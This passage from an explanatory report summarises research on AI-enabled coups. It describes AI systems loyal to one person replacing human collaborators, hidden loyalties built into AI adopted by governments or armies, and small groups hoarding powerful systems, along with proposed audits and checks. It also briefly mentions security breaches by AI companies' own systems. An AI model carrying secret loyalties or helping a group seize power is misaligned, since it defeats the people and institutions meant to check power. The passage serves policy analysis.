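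Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines that danger. A leader who wants to seize power normally needs help from many people, some of whom may refuse. AI systems loyal to one person could replace those people. Someone might also build hidden loyalties into AI systems that a government or army later adopts, or a small group might keep the most powerful systems to itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against such uses, audits for secret loyalties, and wider access to advanced systems among the people who are supposed to check one another's power.

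In 2002, Bostrom warned about a small group controlling the first superintelligence. The newer work adds a sequence of steps at which a company, a legislature or a court might stop such a group. No coup of this kind has happened, so the sequence rests on analogies with past coups and on assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and for global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace their work. Later that month the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, and the United States also announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents. These steps resemble ideas in the Oxford research, but arms control offers similar ideas, and the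 steps may also have been a response to recent serious security breaches by AI companies' own systems. The one documented connection is that the University of Oxford lists Amodei as a co-author of the 2018 report on malicious use. His work on that report is weak evidence that the research led to his proposals, and it has no bearing on why the two governments decided to talk.
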